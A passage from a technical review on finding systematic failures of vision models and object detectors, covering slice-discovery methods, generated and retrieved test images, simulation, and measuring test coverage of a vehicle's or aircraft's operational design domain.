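The results on COCO are much worse, even though Plumb and colleagues used a more lenient definition of success there. PlaneSpot's lead over Domino on COCO could be due to chance, because each figure has a standard error of five points. All four methods did worse when a model had several blind spots, often because they merged separate ones into one group. On COCO they also did worse on narrowly defined blind spots, such as elephants with people, than on broad ones, such as zebras, which is discouraging for anyone looking for rare objects. It is unclear whether blind spots that come from wrong labels are as easy to find as those that arise naturally.

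### What people conclude from a slice

After clustering produces a group of images, someone has to describe what the model gets wrong in them. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested how well people do this. They trained a model to recognise objects in COCO photographs and ran Domino and PlaneSpot on its errors for five classes, including trains, giraffes and broccoli. Fifteen computer science students with some experience of machine learning each saw 12 groups of 20 images and wrote down where the model seemed to perform badly in each group. Some groups came from Domino, some from PlaneSpot, and some were random selections of the model's errors.

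This gave 180 hypotheses. To check one, the researchers used CLIP to find other images that might match the description, confirmed the matches by eye, and measured the model's accuracy on up to 40 of them. A hypothesis counted as correct if accuracy was at least 20 points lower than for the class as a whole. They checked 136 hypotheses and left out the rest because they found fewer than 15 matching images for each.

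| Source of the images | Correct hypotheses | Images that fitted the description, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |

Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant. Domino clearly helped, but more than a quarter of the hypotheses it led to were wrong, and an engineer acting on one of them would collect data to fix a problem that does not exist.

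Hypotheses based on convincing slices were no more likely to be correct. Across Domino and PlaneSpot, 61% of all hypotheses were correct, compared with 60% of those that fitted at least 15 of the 20 images. This is probably because these methods select for errors. Plumb and colleagues give the example of a model that recognises 90% of zebras photographed with people. If a program returned only the other 10%, the slice would be perfectly coherent and the model's accuracy on it would be zero. A user would naturally conclude, wrongly, that the model generally fails on zebras with people.

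People also interpret the same images differently. Three students saw each slice, and all three gave the same explanation for only a quarter of the slices from Domino and PlaneSpot. They gave three different explanations for 30% of those slices.

The study has two weaknesses. Johnson and colleagues apparently took the images they used to check each hypothesis from the same test set that the programs had searched, so some of the errors that suggested a hypothesis may also have counted as evidence for it. The 44 hypotheses they left out had few matching images, and those are the cases that matter most to a team looking for rare objects.

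### Probing a classifier with text

For some models, a team can look for weak slices without any images of them. CLIP learns to match images with text, so a classifier that takes CLIP's image embeddings as input will also accept the embedding of a sentence. *Diagnosing and Rectifying Vision Models Using Language* (Zhang, HaoChen and colleagues, 2023) tested classifiers this way, using descriptions such as "a photo of a waterbird in a forest". Text and image embeddings differ by a roughly constant offset, which is removed by subtracting the average text embedding from the text embeddings and the average image embedding from the image embeddings.

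One classifier was trained on bird pictures in which 95% of the waterbirds had water behind them. Using sentences instead of images, the method predicted 33% accuracy for waterbirds on land, and the accuracy on real images was 32%. The method was less reliable for colours missing from another classifier's training data. It predicted 50% accuracy on pink triangles from text, but the classifier recognised 99% of them in images.

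A text probe can therefore suggest that a model may handle an object missing from the test data poorly, but confirming this requires images of the object. The probe also works only on models built on embeddings of this kind, which rules out lidar detectors such as CenterPoint. Some properties, such as texture or the direction an object faces, are also hard to put into words.

### Slices for detectors

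Most of these methods are designed for images with one label each. A street scene may contain 20 pedestrians, and an embedding of the whole image contains little information about the one the detector missed. Newer methods therefore examine each object separately.

Chen, Zhao and Xu (2025) automated the attribute search in *HiBug2*. They showed GPT, a vision-language model, pairs of pictures from the dataset and asked how the pictures differed. The answers gave them a list of attributes for the objects, their background and the image as a whole. GPT then tagged the dataset with a value for every attribute, and a program searched all combinations of three tags that had at least ten examples. The examples sharing a combination formed a slice, which counted as weak if its average score was at least 0.2 below the overall average. For detectors, the score was the overlap between the predicted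 box and the true one.

For cars and pedestrians in KITTI, this gave between 2,014 and 4,808 weak slices per detector. These cannot all be separate problems, because a small, dark, half-hidden car belongs to many combinations at once and some slices will be weak only by chance. On average, the worst tenth of the slices overlapped by 86% between the four detectors, compared with 31% between three image classifiers. Chen and colleagues conclude that the detectors' failures mostly come from images that are difficult for any detector. If so, replacing one of these detectors with another would not help much.

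*VISLIX* (Yan, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) returns to clustering. It takes the region around each detection and a second region twice as large, so that the embedding includes the surroundings. It clusters only the misses and false alarms, then adds correct detections close to a cluster to calculate the cluster's precision and recall. Language models write an explanation for each slice. Six engineers who worked on driver assistance and automated driving tried the program and found plausible slices, such as cars at airports. One noticed that the clustering had missed a dense group of errors involving people with horses, and added the group by hand.

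The program's explanations were sometimes wrong. For one slice from a dog detector, its explanation was that the detector mistook towels and pillows for parts of a dog, but more likely these objects hid part of the dog. Another slice contained real cars that nobody had labelled, so the detections counted as false alarms were correct.

The program also lets engineers test an idea by typing a description to search for. One engineer, who suspected that snow was a problem, searched for "Car in the snow weather" and got a slice with a recall of 27%, compared with about 78% for cars overall. This result only weakly supports the suspicion, because the search covers only the detector's errors. Correct detections enter the calculation only if they lie close to an error, so the program could easily leave out cars that the detector found in snow without difficulty. The figure also appears to rest on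 only three correct detections and eight misses.

### Generating hypotheses and testing them

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GH-ESD*, reverse the usual order by writing the descriptions before looking for the slices. Their procedure has three stages:

1. A language model lists situations in which a detector might fail, such as a bicycle lying on the ground. A vision-language model also describes objects in the dataset, and the language model turns recurring features into further hypotheses.
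2. For each object and each hypothesis, the vision-language model answers whether the object fits the description. The probability it gives to "yes" rather than "no" becomes a score between 0 and 1.
3. A statistical test checks whether errors become more common as the score rises. The program puts the objects with scores above 0.5 in order, fits a straight line within a window that slides along them, and keeps the hypothesis if the steepest slope exceeds 0.2.

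The test accepted "dumpsters that look like a truck". It rejected very distant cars because their error rate did not rise consistently with the score. It was inconclusive for cars hidden behind trees because there were too few of them.

Taking the steepest slope from many windows makes it easy for noise to pass the threshold. If a window contains five objects with scores of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and the detector fails only on the last, that single error produces a slope of 2.0, ten times the threshold. Zhang and colleagues also tried requiring a statistically significant rank correlation. This worked equally well and held up after a correction for multiple testing, so it seems the better choice.

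They evaluated GH-ESD on their own benchmark of about 12,000 images from COCO, KITTI and a collection of faces. Three researchers studied the errors of several models and defined 21 weak slices for detection, and annotators spent 1,500 hours finding the objects that belonged to them. The score for each slice is the share of the ten best-matching objects that belong to it. GH-ESD averaged 0.73 and HiBug2 averaged 0.63. They also used a language model to judge which descriptions matched the known slices. By this measure, GH-ESD covered 90% of the slices with 102 hypotheses, while HiBug2 covered 71% with 3,666 combinations of tags.

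These figures are hard to apply to a real test set because the benchmark leaves out every error outside its 21 slices. For objects in none of these slices, Zhang and colleagues replaced the model's prediction with the correct answer. This removed the scattered errors that make up much of a real detector's output and cause most false discoveries. It also removed any weak slice that the three researchers had overlooked, so the benchmark cannot measure whether a method finds weak slices that experts would miss, which is the main reason to use such a method.

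Hypotheses drawn only from the language model's general knowledge scored 0.62, compared with 0.21 for those drawn only from the dataset. The method may therefore be best at finding failures that people have already written about.

Of the 21 slices, GH-ESD did worst on the one most relevant to this report, which contained 33 strollers that detectors had mistaken for bicycles. Its best match was "folding bicycle", and only two of its top ten objects belonged to the slice. The slice's small size does not fully explain the result, because the method scored 0.8 on a slice of 12 open suitcases. The vision-language model may have made the same mistake as the detectors.

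### From a suspicion to a confirmed slice

A program that checks thousands of slices will find some that look weak by chance, even if the detector is equally reliable on all of them. Suppose a detector misses 10% of pedestrians at random, and a program examines 10,000 slices of ten pedestrians each. About 7% of the slices will contain three or more misses, so the program will report about 700 slices with a miss rate at least 20 percentage points above average. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (2018), which introduced an early program called Slice Finder, warned of this multiple comparisons problem.

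New data remove most of these false discoveries. If the team draws ten new pedestrians for each of the 700 slices, only about 49 will again have three misses or more. A sound procedure therefore separates the search from the test:

1. Divide the test recordings into a discovery set and a confirmation set before searching. Whole recordings have to stay together, or the same stroller will appear in both.
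2. Search the discovery set with more than one method, and look at the correct detections that resemble each group of errors as well as at the errors.
3. Write each hypothesis down, with its margin, precisely enough for two people to pick out the same objects. An example is "wheelchair users seen from behind, within 30 metres, with recall at least 20 points lower than for all pedestrians".
4. Collect every matching object in the confirmation set without looking at the detector's output.
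5. Compare the miss rate with the average, and correct for the number of hypotheses.

The fourth step takes the most labour. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) uses large language models to annotate a dataset by any criterion a user writes down, and a similar tool could make a first selection of images for people to check. People would still need to search for matches the model missed, because a model that doesn't recognise wheelchairs from behind will leave them out.

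For the fifth step, suppose the detector misses 10% of all pedestrians but 12 of the 40 in the slice (30%). If the slice were no different from the rest, a result at least this bad would occur about four times in 10,000, a *p*-value of 0.0004. If the slice instead had six pedestrians and the detector missed two, the miss rate would be slightly higher (33%), but the *p*-value would be 0.11, and the team could not conclude much.

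A common correction is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. The team sorts the *p*-values of its *m* hypotheses from smallest to largest and finds the largest *k* for which

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\,q$$

The team then accepts the first *k* hypotheses. Under fairly mild conditions, the expected share of false discoveries among them is at most *q*. For example, the team might test ten hypotheses with *q* = 5% and get *p*-values of 0.001, 0.004, 0.012, 0.019, 0.045 and five larger ones, all above 0.05. The fourth value is below its limit of 0.020, but the fifth is above its limit of 0.025 and the rest also fail, so the team accepts four hypotheses. Without a correction, it would have accepted five. With the stricter Bonferroni correction, which compares every value with 0.05/10 = 0.005, it would have accepted only two.

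For safety work, the more lenient correction is usually preferable, and even a *q* of 10% or 20% can make sense, because dismissing a real weak slice could lead to a death, while investigating a harmless one only takes some time. A hypothesis that fails the test has not been disproved. If the confirmation set contains only six matching objects, the right response is to collect more.

Once engineers have looked through the confirmation set's errors for new ideas, or used its images to retrain the model, the set is no longer an independent test, and they need new recordings.

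### Slices that the data do not contain

Methods that search a test set cannot find a weak slice if the set contains no examples of it. If one recording in 1,000 shows a wheelchair user, a test set of 500 recordings has a 61% chance of containing none. A set of 5,000 would contain about five, still below the minimum of ten that HiBug2 requires. *GH-ESD* acknowledges that statistical analysis may not reveal a failure that the data barely represent.

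These methods count an error only when the detector disagrees with the annotation, so missing labels have the same effect as missing objects. For example, the ten nuScenes benchmark classes exclude strollers, so a team that searches the dataset using only those classes could run every program described here without learning that its detector ignores strollers.

Some methods guess at weak slices beyond the data. Chen and colleagues took known weak slices and replaced one tag with a similar one, or asked GPT to suggest difficult combinations. One detector performed 65% worse than its overall level on the slices made by replacing tags and 18% worse on those GPT suggested. The guesses were therefore often good, but the researchers still needed images to check them. When a test set has no such images, a team has to retrieve them from elsewhere or generate them.

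Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that a tool like Domino could give users a false sense of security, because a model may fail on slices the tool did not find. An empty list of weak slices is therefore poor evidence that a detector has no blind spots, especially for objects that appear only a few times in the test data.

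## Searching for failures with generated and retrieved images

Suppose a team suspects that its detector misses wheelchair users seen from behind, but its test set has no such images. The team can search for real ones on the web or in its driving logs, generate them with a text-to-image model, or build the scene in a simulator. Real images are better evidence, but the team may not find any of the rarest objects.

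### Where the images can come from

| Source | Cost | Realism | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web images | Low, apart from checking the matches | Real photographs, but seldom taken from a car | Billions of images, mostly of everyday scenes |
| Fleet logs | High to record, lower to search | The car's own cameras and lidar | Only what the fleet has driven past |
| Generated images | Low, apart from checking the pictures | Often convincing to people, but different from camera data | Almost anything that words can describe |
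| Simulation | High for each new object, then low per run | Exact control, artificial appearance | Anything somebody has modelled, including how the car responds |

Image generators can produce examples of very rare objects much faster than a fleet can record them. At the hypothetical rate of 0.2 loose horses per million miles, a fleet would need to drive about 200 million miles to record 40 of them. At two million miles a week, that takes nearly two years, while a generator can produce 40 images of loose horses in minutes. However, a text-to-image model produces only camera images, so it can't test a lidar detector. Simulators can also produce lidar points.

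### Searching the web with a person in charge

Gao, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models*, built a tool called AdaVision for searching LAION-5B, a collection of five billion web images with captions. The user types a description, such as "stop sign", and the search then repeats these steps:

1. CLIP retrieves the images whose embeddings lie closest to the query.
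2. The tested model processes them, and the user marks some of the results as right, wrong or off-topic.
3. The tool blends the embeddings of up to three marked images, preferably failures, with the embedding of the description. The blend becomes the next query.
4. Small classifiers trained on the user's marks sort the new results so that likely failures come first.

A language model also suggests new descriptions to try. In a study with 40 participants, people found nearly twice as many failures in 15 to 20 minutes as with a version that searched by text alone. Some found that Google's commercial detector missed stop signs and bicycles partly covered by snow.

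The search steers towards failures, so the share of failures in its results is not an error rate. To estimate one, Gao and colleagues retrieved new images using only the final descriptions and left out any that users had already seen. A strong image classifier failed on 28.5% of them, compared with 7% to 9% for descriptions from the clustering method Domino and 1.3% for ordinary pictures of the same objects. The researchers judged these images themselves and ran the AdaVision sessions for two of the six classes. This may have helped their tool a little, but the gap is wide.

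AdaVision depends on CLIP to find images, and Gao and colleagues report that CLIP's retrieval gets worse as descriptions become more complex. Web photographs are also easier than most road scenes, so although failing to detect a large, centred wheelchair shows a problem, a detector that succeeds may still miss the same wheelchair at 30 metres.

### Searching driving logs

Fleet logs show objects as the car's own sensors record them, but someone has to find the few relevant seconds. *Semantic-Drive* (Guillen-Perez, 2025) uses several models to find them and tests this approach on 2,550 moments from nuScenes. An open-vocabulary detector first lists every object it scores above 0.15, a low threshold that keeps doubtful objects on the list. Three vision-language models then check the list against the images and describe the scene in a fixed format, and a language model merges their reports.

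On 108 hand-picked frames, the system found 97% of the target hazards and conditions, and 71% of its tags were correct. A plain CLIP search found 48%. The best single vision-language model found 93% with the detector's list. Without the list, it found 81% and often missed distant cones and debris. Debris was still the full system's weakest category, with a recall of 75%.

These figures are probably too favourable. The annotator checked the frames using a form pre-filled with the system's answers, and plausible wrong answers are easy to miss. Most of the frames also contained a hazard, unlike most frames in a real log. Suppose one frame in 1,000 shows a wheelchair user, and a system flags 90% of those frames and 1% of the others. Only about one flagged frame in 12 would then show a wheelchair user, though checking the flagged frames would still be far less work than checking every frame.

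The full system takes about a minute per frame on one consumer graphics card. Electricity costs only 85 cents per 1,000 frames, but an hour of driving at two frames a second would take the card five days to process. A large fleet would have to use a faster model to select frames first, and the full system would never check any it missed.

The system found a wheelchair user in an active traffic lane, and one of the vision-language models described the person correctly. But the fixed format had no entry for wheelchairs, so the system filed the person as a cyclist. An engineer who later searched the tags for wheelchair users would not have found this frame. The detector's word list also left out wheelchairs and strollers. As with the nuScenes benchmark, a short list of categories hid a rare object, even though this tool is meant to find such objects.

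### PromptAttack and the orange minivan

Metzen, Hutmacher and colleagues (2023), in *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups*, introduced PromptAttack, a method developed at Bosch that needs no test images at all. Its image generator and the classifiers it tested are old by now, but the procedure is easy to follow, and the group compared one result with real photographs. The main experiment looked for minivans that image classifiers would mistake for other vehicles:

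1. The researchers defined five attributes: four viewpoints, four sizes, 13 colours, six kinds of weather and 15 backgrounds. This gives 18,720 combinations.
2. They chose 1,230 of these, so that every combination of values for any three attributes appeared at least once.
3. They turned each combination into a prompt and generated 16 images from it with Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model.
4. They ran each classifier on the images and ranked the combinations by its median confidence, either in "minivan" or in a particular wrong class such as "snowplow".

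The experiment needed 19,680 images instead of about 300,000. Using the median makes the ranking less sensitive to bad images. If the generator draws a pickup in three of the 16 images, the median confidence in "minivan" hardly changes, but if it draws pickups in nine, the median reflects confidence on images of the wrong vehicle. The median can also hide real failures. If a classifier fails badly on four images and is confident about the other 12, the combination looks harmless, even though the classifier gets one image in four wrong.

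Several classifiers were most likely to mistake a minivan for a snowplow when it was small, orange and seen from behind in a snowy forest. VGG16, an older classifier, labelled 25% of these images as snowplows, while the newer ConvNeXt-B did so for only 1%. Another classifier, ViT-B/16, made this error on 300 of 1,000 images but recognised the minivan consistently when only one attribute differed from an ordinary scene. This is another learned shortcut, but it takes several cues at once to trigger it. Metzen and colleagues suggest a plausible cause: snowplows are more often orange and more often in snow than minivans are, and a plow at the front can't be seen from behind.

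The group then used CLIP to find real photographs of the same scene in LAION-5B and removed poor matches by hand, which left 16. Two older classifiers, VGG16 and ResNet50, each classified eight of them as snowplows, and ConvNeXt-B classified six as snowplows.

Sixteen images can provide good evidence that the failure is real, but they are too few to show how common it is. Even if a classifier ordinarily called one minivan in ten a snowplow, it would make six or more such errors in 16 images only about three times in 1,000. The 95% interval for the error rate is about 15% to 65% for six errors and 25% to 75% for eight, so this check can't establish that ConvNeXt-B is better than VGG16. These intervals also assume 16 independent photographs chosen without regard to the result, but web searches often return several pictures of the same vehicle.

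The check casts doubt on the 1%. ConvNeXt-B's error rate on real photographs was almost certainly much higher, so a team that relied on the generated images would have wrongly cleared the model. The generated minivans may have been too easy to classify. Many were shown from the side, although the prompt asked for a rear view, and a side view shows that there is no plow. The researchers had also given the word "minivan" extra weight in the prompt to ensure the generator drew one, which could have made the minivans unusually typical.

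### Changing one thing at a time in a simulator

A simulator gives engineers more control over the scene than a prompt does. *Fail2Drive* (2026), a set of simulated driving tests, pairs each unusual route with an ordinary one at the same location and with the same traffic. If the car fails only on the unusual route, the change that made the route unusual is very likely the cause. *Fail2Drive* does not argue that its results transfer directly to real roads.

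When many attributes could matter, it is not obvious which scenes to render. Sarkar (2026), in *Synthetic Designed Experiments for Diagnosing Vision Model Failures*, borrows a method from the statistics of experiments. The engineer renders a planned set of scenes, records the model's loss on each, and calculates for every attribute

$$F = \frac{\text{variation in loss between the attribute's values}}{\text{variation in loss within each value}}$$

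An attribute with a high *F* strongly affects the errors. Sarkar tested the calculation on pictures of simple shapes, with a classifier that had seen only a few of 40 orientations and had learned to associate each shape with a horizontal position. The calculation revealed both faults, with an *F* of 45.9 for orientation and 2.1 for position.

The paper proposes that eight images can be enough for five attributes, but this experiment used 5,000 images. Examining each attribute separately is also a poor way to find failures like the orange minivan, where no single change misled ViT-B/16. To find these, an engineer also has to calculate the effects of combinations of attributes, which takes more images.

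### Models that search for another model's failures

Several recent systems use one model to find another's failures, with little human help. In *VisionPsy-Nano* (Hashmi, Zolfaghari and colleagues, 2026), a vision-language model with 27 billion parameters tests one with 460 million, small enough for a phone. The large model keeps a catalogue of the small one's weaknesses. In each round it receives an image, usually from a source where the small model has often failed, and writes questions that target known weaknesses. It then grades the answers with the image in view, groups the recent failures and rewrites the catalogue. The search found kinds of failure that the researchers had not initially listed, such as gibberish arithmetic. Because the method generates new questions but not new images, it cannot reveal failures on objects that appear in none of the existing images.

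In *Differences That Matter*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2025) also had the searching model request new images. They trained a vision-language model to write difficult questions, prompts for an image generator and instructions for an image editor. They rewarded it whenever the tested model's answer differed from that of a group of reference models. After training, 91% of its 20,000 attempts exposed a confirmed error in a three-billion-parameter model, compared with 21% before training. This rate measures how efficiently the search finds errors but not how varied they are, since thousands of errors can come from the same weakness. The researchers counted more than 20 types of failure in all.

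The searching model had only four billion parameters and was not much larger than the model it tested. The errors were credible because the reference models agreed with each other. Liu and colleagues assume that a question is answerable if the reference models agree, and that the tested model is rarely right when all of them are wrong. However, the search is not rewarded for finding a blind spot that all the models share. The four detectors tested on KITTI, for example, had largely the same weak slices, so a search based on disagreement between them would have missed most of these.

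This kind of search can also produce a wrong explanation. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) addresses this with an agent that checks each conclusion against the tested model's behaviour and revises it if the two don't match.

### When the generator draws the wrong thing

The most serious objection to generated tests is that some objects are also rare in the generator's training images. If those images include few wheelchairs seen from behind, the generator may produce something else, and the detector is then correct not to report a wheelchair. The generator may also produce the same typical wheelchair every time, so the detector passes a test that is too easy.

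Metzen and colleagues generated images for 100 combinations of colour, background and type of car, and CLIP classified about 89% of the images as matching the requested combination. Newer versions of Stable Diffusion did worse than the one they used, partly because the car's colour leaked into the background, so a team has to repeat this check whenever it changes the generator. *FailureAtlas* (2025) maps the failures of text-to-image models automatically, which could show a team which objects its generator draws badly.

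Testing several models on the same images also helps distinguish model errors from faulty images. ConvNeXt-B recognised nearly all the orange minivans, so the images that VGG16 misclassified probably did show minivans. If every model fails, the image may not show the intended object or the models may share a blind spot, so a person has to check the image.

In *Can Synthetic UAV Benchmarks Be Trusted?*, Zhi, Du and colleagues (2026) used an image model to add road debris to real drone footage, which kept the viewpoint and background close to real ones. A vision-language model rejected blurred or implausible results, and a person reviewed each remaining image. One annotator drew the bounding boxes and another checked them.

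Human reviewers can catch a wrong object in a generated image, but not every difference from real images. *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026) reports that neural networks can easily distinguish generated images from real ones, even when people find it hard. In one experiment, the researchers trained a classifier with correct labels on generated images and wrong labels on real ones. Testing it only on generated images could not reveal that it failed on real ones. Ordinary training would not produce such an extreme case, but the experiment shows that good results on generated images do not guarantee good results on real ones.

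### Whether synthetic failures predict real ones

Zhi and colleagues tested four systems on 76 real and 200 generated images of road debris.

| System | F1, real | F1, generated | False boxes per image, real | False boxes per image, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.742 | 0.667 | 0.26 | 1.22 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.542 | 0.443 | 1.55 | 2.66 |
| LocateAnything-3B | 0.518 | 0.395 | 0.38 | 2.51 |
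| Rex-Omni | 0.467 | 0.262 | 1.91 | 10.24 |

The systems ranked in the same order on both sets, although only Gemini's lead over the others was statistically clear. Their scores differed between the sets. Every system had more false alarms on the generated images, and Rex-Omni had about five times as many.

In a second comparison, with four other detectors and eight classes of road user, even the ranking changed: Faster R-CNN was first on real images and last on generated ones. This result is weaker than it looks, because the four detectors were within about two points of each other on the real images, and the generated set contained quite different scenes, such as fires and water rescues. Zhi and colleagues also found that the generated images had too few small objects. In three of five kinds of scene, only about 1% of the generated objects were as small as the smallest quarter of the real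 ones, which for a car would leave out distant strollers.

Other studies differ on whether synthetic images are easier or harder for models than real ones. *What's in Common?* (2025) found that models generally had more trouble with synthetic images, perhaps because of their unusual backgrounds and object sizes. In *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (2026), classifiers trained on generated images were far more accurate on new images from the same generator than on real ones, with 98% against 10% in the most extreme case. A team that adds generated images to its training data should therefore not test on images from the same generator.

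Simulation has been somewhat more reliable, at least for comparing models. *FailBench* (2026) tests how well models judge whether a robot has completed its task. The models ranked almost the same on real and simulated examples, with a rank correlation of 0.95.

The most direct evidence on individual failures comes from a small wheeled robot that steers by camera. In *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search*, Sohail, Illaramendi and Arrieta (2026) added patches of noise to the robot's camera images. They tested each of 60 patch patterns twice in simulation and then on the real robot, giving 120 comparisons.

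| | Real robot left the track | Real robot stayed on it |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated robot left the track | 58 | 3 |
| Simulated robot stayed on it | 28 | 31 |

The real robot failed in 95% of the cases where the simulated robot failed, and in 47% of the cases where the simulated robot did not. The real track had tighter turns, which probably explains some of the missed failures, and noise patches are not rare objects. Still, the pattern matches the minivan experiment, where ConvNeXt-B almost passed on generated images but failed on more than a third of the real ones. A failure on synthetic images is a good reason to look for real examples, but a pass is weak evidence that the model is safe.

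If neither the web nor the logs contain enough real examples, a team can sometimes stage them. For wheelchair users seen from behind, it could borrow several kinds of wheelchair and record volunteers on a closed road, at different distances and in different light. A few days of recording would provide real camera and lidar data at the distances where the car has to brake. A loose horse is harder to arrange, and a dummy has to stand in for a child running into the road, which again raises some of the doubts about realism.

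## Judging whether the test data cover the operating conditions

Retrieved, generated and staged images all add to the test set, and the team has to decide when it is broad enough. The usual measure is coverage, the share of conditions on a predefined list that the test data contain. A condition that nobody listed can't lower coverage when it is missing from the test data.

### Filling the cells of the ODD

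The simplest way to measure coverage is to divide the operational design domain (ODD) into a grid. An engineer picks dimensions, such as light, weather and distance, and splits each into bins. Each combination of bins is a cell, for example "night, rain, 30 to 50 metres", and coverage is the share of cells that contain at least one test. Four dimensions with ten bins each give 10,000 cells, and eight give 100 million, so it is hard to keep the grid small without leaving out something important.

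Aviation has an explicit requirement for this. Objective DM-08 in the machine-learning guidance of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks for test data that cover the whole ODD "with the necessary level of completeness and representativeness". Completeness means that every cell has data, and representativeness means that the data have the same proportions as real use. The guidance doesn't settle how to demonstrate either. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, propose a procedure for completeness:

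1. Merge related dimensions, such as the type and intensity of precipitation.
2. Work out which dimensions depend on one another.
3. Remove cells that are physically impossible or harmless.
4. Divide each dimension into bins, with narrower bins where small differences matter more for safety.
5. Count the cells that contain at least one test, and turn the empty ones into new tests.

They tried it on VerticalCAS, an experimental system that advises pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. Its inputs are the altitude difference, the vertical speeds of both aircraft, the time until they are closest, and the system's previous advice. Dividing these inputs into the chosen bins gives 55.3 million cells. The researchers reduced this to 192,000 by ignoring the previous advice and assuming that the other aircraft flies level.

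They then removed altitude differences too large to close in the time remaining. At the maximum vertical speed of about 53 feet per second, an aircraft with ten seconds left can close 533 feet. A near-collision means passing within 100 feet, so in this case they removed any difference above 633 feet. They also removed encounters in which the aircraft were already moving apart vertically.

| | Cells | Cells with data | Coverage |
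|---|---|---|---|
| Before removing cells | 192,000 | 6,455 | 3.36% |
| After removing cells | 76,416 | 2,001 | 2.62% |

The data came from older simulations not designed for coverage, so low figures were to be expected. Still, a very large test set can be very repetitive. The simulations produced 1.97 million rows, and the procedure then removed more than two-thirds of the cells they reached.

The reduction may miss some safety-relevant combinations, although Stefani and colleagues state that it keeps them all. If two aircraft are moving apart and the network wrongly advises the pilot to reverse, the advice itself can create a conflict, so an error in the removed cells could be serious. The network also still receives its previous advice as an input, so it could fail after one particular piece of advice in a cell that counts as covered. A team working on cars would make a similar mistake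 if it deleted "pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk" because people are not supposed to cross there.

### Completeness and representativeness

A test set can be complete and still have the wrong proportions. Suppose that 60% of a car's driving takes place on dry days, 15% on wet days, 20% on dry nights and 5% on wet nights, but that the test set is 97% dry days and 1% each of the others. Every cell has data, so completeness is 100%. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures the mismatch between the share *P* of each cell in real use and its share *Q* in the test data:

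$$D_{\text{KL}} = \sum_{i} P_i \ln\frac{P_i}{Q_i}$$

The value is zero when the proportions match exactly, and about 0.80 here. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, suggest treating values below 0.15 as good and values of 0.5 or more as a failure. These limits come from the researchers, not the regulator.

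In simulations of vertical collision avoidance, about 90% of the bins for altitude difference contained data, but the divergence from the target distribution was 1.04. Most of the data lay within 500 feet, while the target stretched to 2,800 feet. The time until closest approach had data in every bin and a divergence of only 0.0002. The researchers had assumed the altitude target from expert knowledge, and they acknowledge that realistic encounters also cluster at small differences, so the high divergence may be partly due to the target. Checking representativeness requires knowing the true proportions, which are often unknown for rare objects.

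They also tried the chi-squared test, a standard check of whether data fit a distribution, which EASA's guidance mentions. It rejected even the time variable, although the fit was nearly perfect. For a given mismatch in proportions, the chi-squared statistic grows with the number of samples *n*, so in a dataset this large the test treats a trivial mismatch as significant. A measure called Cramér's *V* avoids this by dividing by the sample size:

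$$V = \sqrt{\frac{\chi^2}{n}}$$

For rare objects, completeness and representativeness conflict. If one pedestrian in 400 uses a wheelchair, a representative test set needs about 120,000 pedestrians to include the 299 wheelchair users required to show a miss rate below 1%. Seeking out wheelchair users is far cheaper. The team can then measure each group separately and weight each result by that group's share in real use. The test set does not have to be representative as long as the team knows the true shares and reports the result for each group.

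### Sixteen tests for 1,024 combinations

Five attributes with four values each make 4<sup>5</sup> = 1,024 combinations. If a team can't test them all, it can at least test every pair of values from different attributes. There are ten ways to choose two of the five attributes, and each choice has 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of values, so there are 160 pairs. Each test covers ten of them, one for each choice of two attributes, so the team needs at least sixteen tests. An orthogonal array, a well-known mathematical design, covers each pair exactly once in sixteen tests.

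Suppose the attributes are the kind of road user (adult, child, wheelchair user or cyclist), the side seen, the light, the weather and the distance. Four of the sixteen tests then show a wheelchair user:

| Seen from | Light | Weather | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front | Night, unlit road | Fog | 30–45 m |
| Behind | Night, street lights | Clear | 15–30 m |
| Left | Daylight | Rain | 45–60 m |
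| Right | Dusk | Snow | Under 15 m |

Every side, kind of light, type of weather and distance appears once with a wheelchair user. Suppose the detector misses wheelchair users only when it sees them from behind on an unlit road. One of the sixteen tests shows a wheelchair user from behind, another shows a wheelchair user on an unlit road, and a third shows a cyclist from behind on an unlit road. The detector passes all three, and the failure never appears despite 100% pair coverage.

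This is normal when an error needs three attributes at once. There are 640 combinations of three values, and the sixteen tests contain 160 of them, so any given one has a 25% chance of being tested. Covering all 640 takes at least 64 tests, and a design with exactly 64 exists for five attributes with four values each. Even those 64 tests can miss errors that need four or more attributes, as was apparently the case when an orange minivan was mistaken for a snowplow.

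According to Stefani and colleagues, EASA expects pair coverage of the ODD's parameters under objective LM-16. Their own procedure for completeness is much stricter and requires a test in every remaining cell of the full grid. Pair coverage can find simple interactions with relatively few tests, which is useful before the team has decided where to test more thoroughly. But each combination appears in only one test, which can reveal a failure that occurs every time but will usually miss one that occurs one time in ten.

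### Scenario coverage

A single image can't show whether a car keeps waiting after a truck hides a police officer, so teams also measure coverage over scenarios, which are short stretches of traffic, such as another car cutting in. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database* (de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp, 2024) describes two types of scenario coverage. Type I measures how well the collected scenarios cover the ODD. Type II measures how well they cover what is in the recordings, so that nothing important in the raw data goes unused.

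For Type I, they attach tags to the scenarios, such as "truck" or "vehicle changing lane to the left", and count the scenarios *N*(*L*, *C*) that have tag *L* and belong to category *C*. With a required minimum of *n* examples per combination, coverage is

$$\text{Coverage}(n) = \frac{1}{n\,|\mathcal{L}|\,|\mathcal{C}|}\sum_{L}\sum_{C}\min\big(n,\,N(L,C)\big)$$

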